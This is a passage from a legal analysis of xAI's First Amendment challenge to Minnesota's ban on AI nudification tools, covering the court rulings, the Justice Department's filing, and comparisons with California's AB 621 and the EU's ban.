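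xAI replied that a law can violate the First Amendment by restricting the means of speaking. It cited *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax that Minnesota had imposed on the ink and paper newspapers use. The state answered that the challenger in that case was a newspaper, which was itself speaking. It had a similar answer for xAI's other cases.

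The distinction is accurate, but it doesn't show that software companies can never object. If a state banned any program able to draw the governor unflatteringly, that law would also regulate a tool, and the company selling the program would be the obvious party to challenge it. If only users could sue, the company might remove the feature, and users would have to sue over a feature that no one offered anymore.

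The state's better argument is that xAI cannot assert its users' rights. Someone who challenges a law as overbroad may sometimes assert other people's rights, but must have interests consistent with theirs. The Minnesota Attorney General argued that xAI's interests are the opposite of its users', because it forbids them to nudify real people, suspends those who try and has sued one.

This argument works well for users who want to undress a stranger, because xAI would hardly claim to represent them. But the law also covers pictures that xAI was apparently willing to make, such as the sumo wrestlers, and the company and its users want the same thing for those. A judge could let xAI raise the rights of users who want swimwear or satire, but not of those who want nudes. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway similarly let Character Technologies assert its users' rights.

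### A tool or a picture

The state's lawyers also argued that the law regulates conduct and is content-neutral, because it governs what software can do. They cited *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a ban on tools for getting around the digital locks on copyrighted works. The court compared selling such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores.

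The comparison is not very close. A judge can tell whether a program breaks a digital lock without knowing what the film behind it is about. But to decide whether Grok has nudified someone, the judge has to examine what part of the body the picture shows and how real it looks. An editor that adds a hat to the same photograph is lawful. Indianapolis lost with a similar argument, that it was regulating subordination rather than speech, and so did Colorado in *Chiles*, when it called a counselor's words a treatment.

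A court will therefore probably find the law content-based, as the highest courts of Texas and Indiana did with laws on real intimate images. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, but Minnesota could use Justice Kagan's concurrence in *Chiles* to argue for a more lenient test, because the state does not seem to be trying to suppress any particular opinion.

Minnesota also argued that the First Amendment does not protect many of the pictures, including what it called "revenge porn." It cited *State v. Casillas*, but that decision upheld the state's law against revenge porn under strict scrutiny and did not treat the images as unprotected.

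The state's claim about children also needs qualification, because the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, decided *United States v. Anderson*. A court following *Anderson* might give a picture of a nudified child some First Amendment protection and still uphold the law under strict scrutiny. Minnesota would therefore probably win on those pictures, but on different grounds from the ones it argued.

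### The state's case for going after the source

xAI does not seriously dispute that Minnesota has an important interest. The state says the company conceded a compelling one. The words its brief quotes are narrower, because they refer to a "legitimate interest" in stopping people from disseminating fake nudes without consent. A court could accept that interest and still ask why the law covers pictures that nobody disseminated or whose subjects agreed to them.

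The best evidence that a law should cover undistributed pictures came from three women who testified to a House committee in February 2026. A man they trusted had used photographs of them and more than 80 other women to make pornographic images. Molly Kelly, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she did not know where the pictures were. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt. Jessica Guistolise said that when she goes out to dinner, she looks around and wonders who knows about the pictures.

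These injuries came from the woman learning that the picture existed and that she could not control it. None required a stranger to see it and think less of her. This supports the state's view that the harm starts when the software makes the picture. If the subject never finds out, however, the state has to rely on a more abstract injury to her dignity.

Minnesota also argued that existing laws are not enough, comparing laws about distribution to setting out buckets in a flooding room without stopping the leak. A removal law helps only after somebody has found the picture, and a prosecutor needs a culprit the state can identify and reach. RAINN, an anti-sexual-violence organization, told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. It also reported that 16 nudification websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024.

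It cited *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005) for legal support. In that case, the Supreme Court discussed suing the distributor of file-sharing software when it is impractical to sue every person who copies music, but it held such a distributor liable because it had promoted its software for infringement. *Grokster* is therefore a good precedent for a law against apps marketed with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want," which RAINN quoted to legislators, but it gives little support for penalizing a company that tried and failed to prevent the abuse.

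### The pictures that cause trouble

Because xAI has challenged the law on its face, *Moody v. NetChoice* requires it to compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones, not just give a few unfair examples. Minnesota says xAI has offered no count of lawful pictures. As for the constitutional applications, xAI itself says that its reports of child sexual abuse material led to at least 244 arrests in 2026.

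The arrests show that the abuse is extensive, but not what share of the pictures covered by the law are abusive. The facial challenge may depend on what "intimate part" means. If the term covers only bare bodies, most of the pictures are probably fakes made without their subjects' consent, and the challenge should fail. If it also covers inner thighs and men's chests, the law applies to beach scenes and gym jokes, which could be very numerous. The state's broad reading lets it pursue the makers of bikini fakes, but it also gives xAI its best examples for challenging the law.

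Minnesota suggested that the federal court could ask the state supreme court what "intimate part" means. Indianapolis didn't have that option because Easterbrook considered its ordinance too clear for a state court to save through interpretation. A narrower reading of "intimate part" would make Minnesota's law easier to defend, but victims of the bikini edits would lose the most protection.

The state's answers on satire were less convincing. It said the law "fully exempts" parody because nobody would take a parody for fact. But the law's test is whether the body looks real, and a parody can look real, as *South Park* showed with its naked President Trump. The state also says in its brief that a user may create the shirtless strongman without an automatic tool, which implies that making the same joke with Grok could be unlawful. It is hard to call the law narrow if only skilled artists can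 mock politicians this way.

On consent, the state argued that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. In *Green*, the judges similarly reasoned that a teacher who wanted to show part of a film in class could use a DVD player. This argument may be enough under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, a court would probably ask why Minnesota did not exempt people who consent, as the laws on genuine images do.

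One reasonable reply is that software cannot tell whether the woman in a photograph agreed, and a user who intends to humiliate her will tick a box saying that she did. RAINN reported that in one study fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent. But a service could verify consent in other ways, for example by letting people edit only photographs that match a live picture of themselves. Minnesota would have to show that such checks are much less effective than a ban.

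Strict liability is the law's other serious weakness. The state answered that xAI clearly knows how to find and count illegal uses of Grok and cannot pretend ignorance. That is a good answer to a company that ignores a known problem, but it does not explain why a company with excellent filters should owe up to $500,000 because one user got around them. Like the booksellers in *Smith v. California*, an image company would have a reason to be overcautious under this law, and it might refuse to make any image that shows a real person's skin.

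A Minnesota court might reduce the problem by ruling that a company does not "allow" what it has taken reasonable steps to prevent. But the law also forbids a service to "nudify an image or video on behalf of a user," which is harder to read that way because Grok itself produces the picture.

### Three rulings in nine weeks

A challenger who wants to block a law during a lawsuit must persuade the judge of four things: it will probably win, it will otherwise suffer harm that no later judgment can repair, this harm outweighs the harm to the other side, and blocking the law is in the public interest. Judge Donovan Frank decided both of xAI's requests without deciding whether xAI was likely to win.

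xAI had asked for an emergency order on July 29. In Frank's two-page *Order* (2026) of July 31, he refused it because the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. Such a delay, he wrote, "suggests that harm is not immediate." The state pointed out that opponents of its new ban on prediction markets, which was due to take effect on the same day, had sued by early June and got a decision in July.

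After a hearing on August 19, the judge denied the longer-lasting preliminary injunction on September 4. He found no irreparable harm and wrote that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would resolve them when he ruled on Minnesota's request to dismiss the case. He had put that request on hold on September 1 after both sides asked him to, according to the *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* page on AI Challenge Watch, a website that tracks challenges to state AI laws.

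Frank's reasoning about delay had support in Eighth Circuit cases. Earlier in 2026, that court had affirmed a decision against challengers of Minnesota's election deepfake law, in which the trial judge also counted delay against them. The state's argument that xAI stood to lose only money, which damages could replace, is less convincing because states are generally immune from damages in federal court. A company may therefore never recover what an unconstitutional law costs it.

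xAI appealed the same day. It disputed that it had been slow and said that Grok had "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On October 2, the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction for the duration of the appeal. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS, reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons.

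The order shows that xAI's delay was not enough to rule out relief. The judges may also doubt that the law is constitutional, since a company's chance of winning is one factor they normally consider. But they may only have thought it safer to keep things as they were while they studied a difficult question. The order is temporary and, like the Supreme Court's one-paragraph order in *Hudnut*, gives no reasons.

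It is also unclear whether the injunction protects companies other than xAI. News reports describe the whole ban as paused, but xAI had asked Judge Frank to stop enforcement against itself, and the only defendant is Attorney General Keith Ellison. If the Eighth Circuit granted no more than that, Minnesota can still pursue the operators of other nudification apps, and women whose pictures have been nudified may still be able to sue.

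### The Justice Department's filing

On August 18, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the federal government's views on a case it is not part of. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* adds that the department warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry.

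The comparison with federal law is accurate. The criminal part of the Take It Down Act punishes people who knowingly publish or threaten to publish an image, while Minnesota's law requires neither publication nor knowledge. But states often go further than Congress, and that does not violate the First Amendment. The filing helps xAI mainly by giving the court an example of a narrower law. Concern about a patchwork of state laws is an argument for Congress to pass a national rule.

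### California and the European Union

California's AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, is easier to defend. It lets a person shown in a sexual deepfake sue those who make and disclose it, as well as anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids them. A company that keeps a deepfake pornography site running, for example by hosting it or handling its payments, has 30 days to stop serving the site after receiving evidence of what the site is doing. If the company continues past that deadline, the law presumes that it is responsible. Damages can reach $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

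Liability under AB 621 depends on consent and requires some fault, so the law avoids two of xAI's main objections to Minnesota's law. xAI can point to AB 621 to show that a less restrictive law is possible. Minnesota can answer that AB 621 would be less effective because it applies only after someone discloses a picture and someone else complains. A general-purpose service like Grok, which mostly makes lawful pictures, could also argue under AB 621 that it did not recklessly help any particular user.

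The European Union's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026, the European Commission announced that month. The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Like Minnesota's law, it regulates the companies that supply these systems and applies even if no image has spread. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher.

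But the European ban applies only when the person shown has not consented, and a company can comply by taking reasonable measures to keep its system from making such pictures. European courts also have more freedom than American ones to weigh speech against dignity, much as Canada's judges did in *Butler*. If one determined user got past a company's strong filters, the company would therefore have a good defense in Europe, but in Minnesota it would have that defense only if a court read it into the law.
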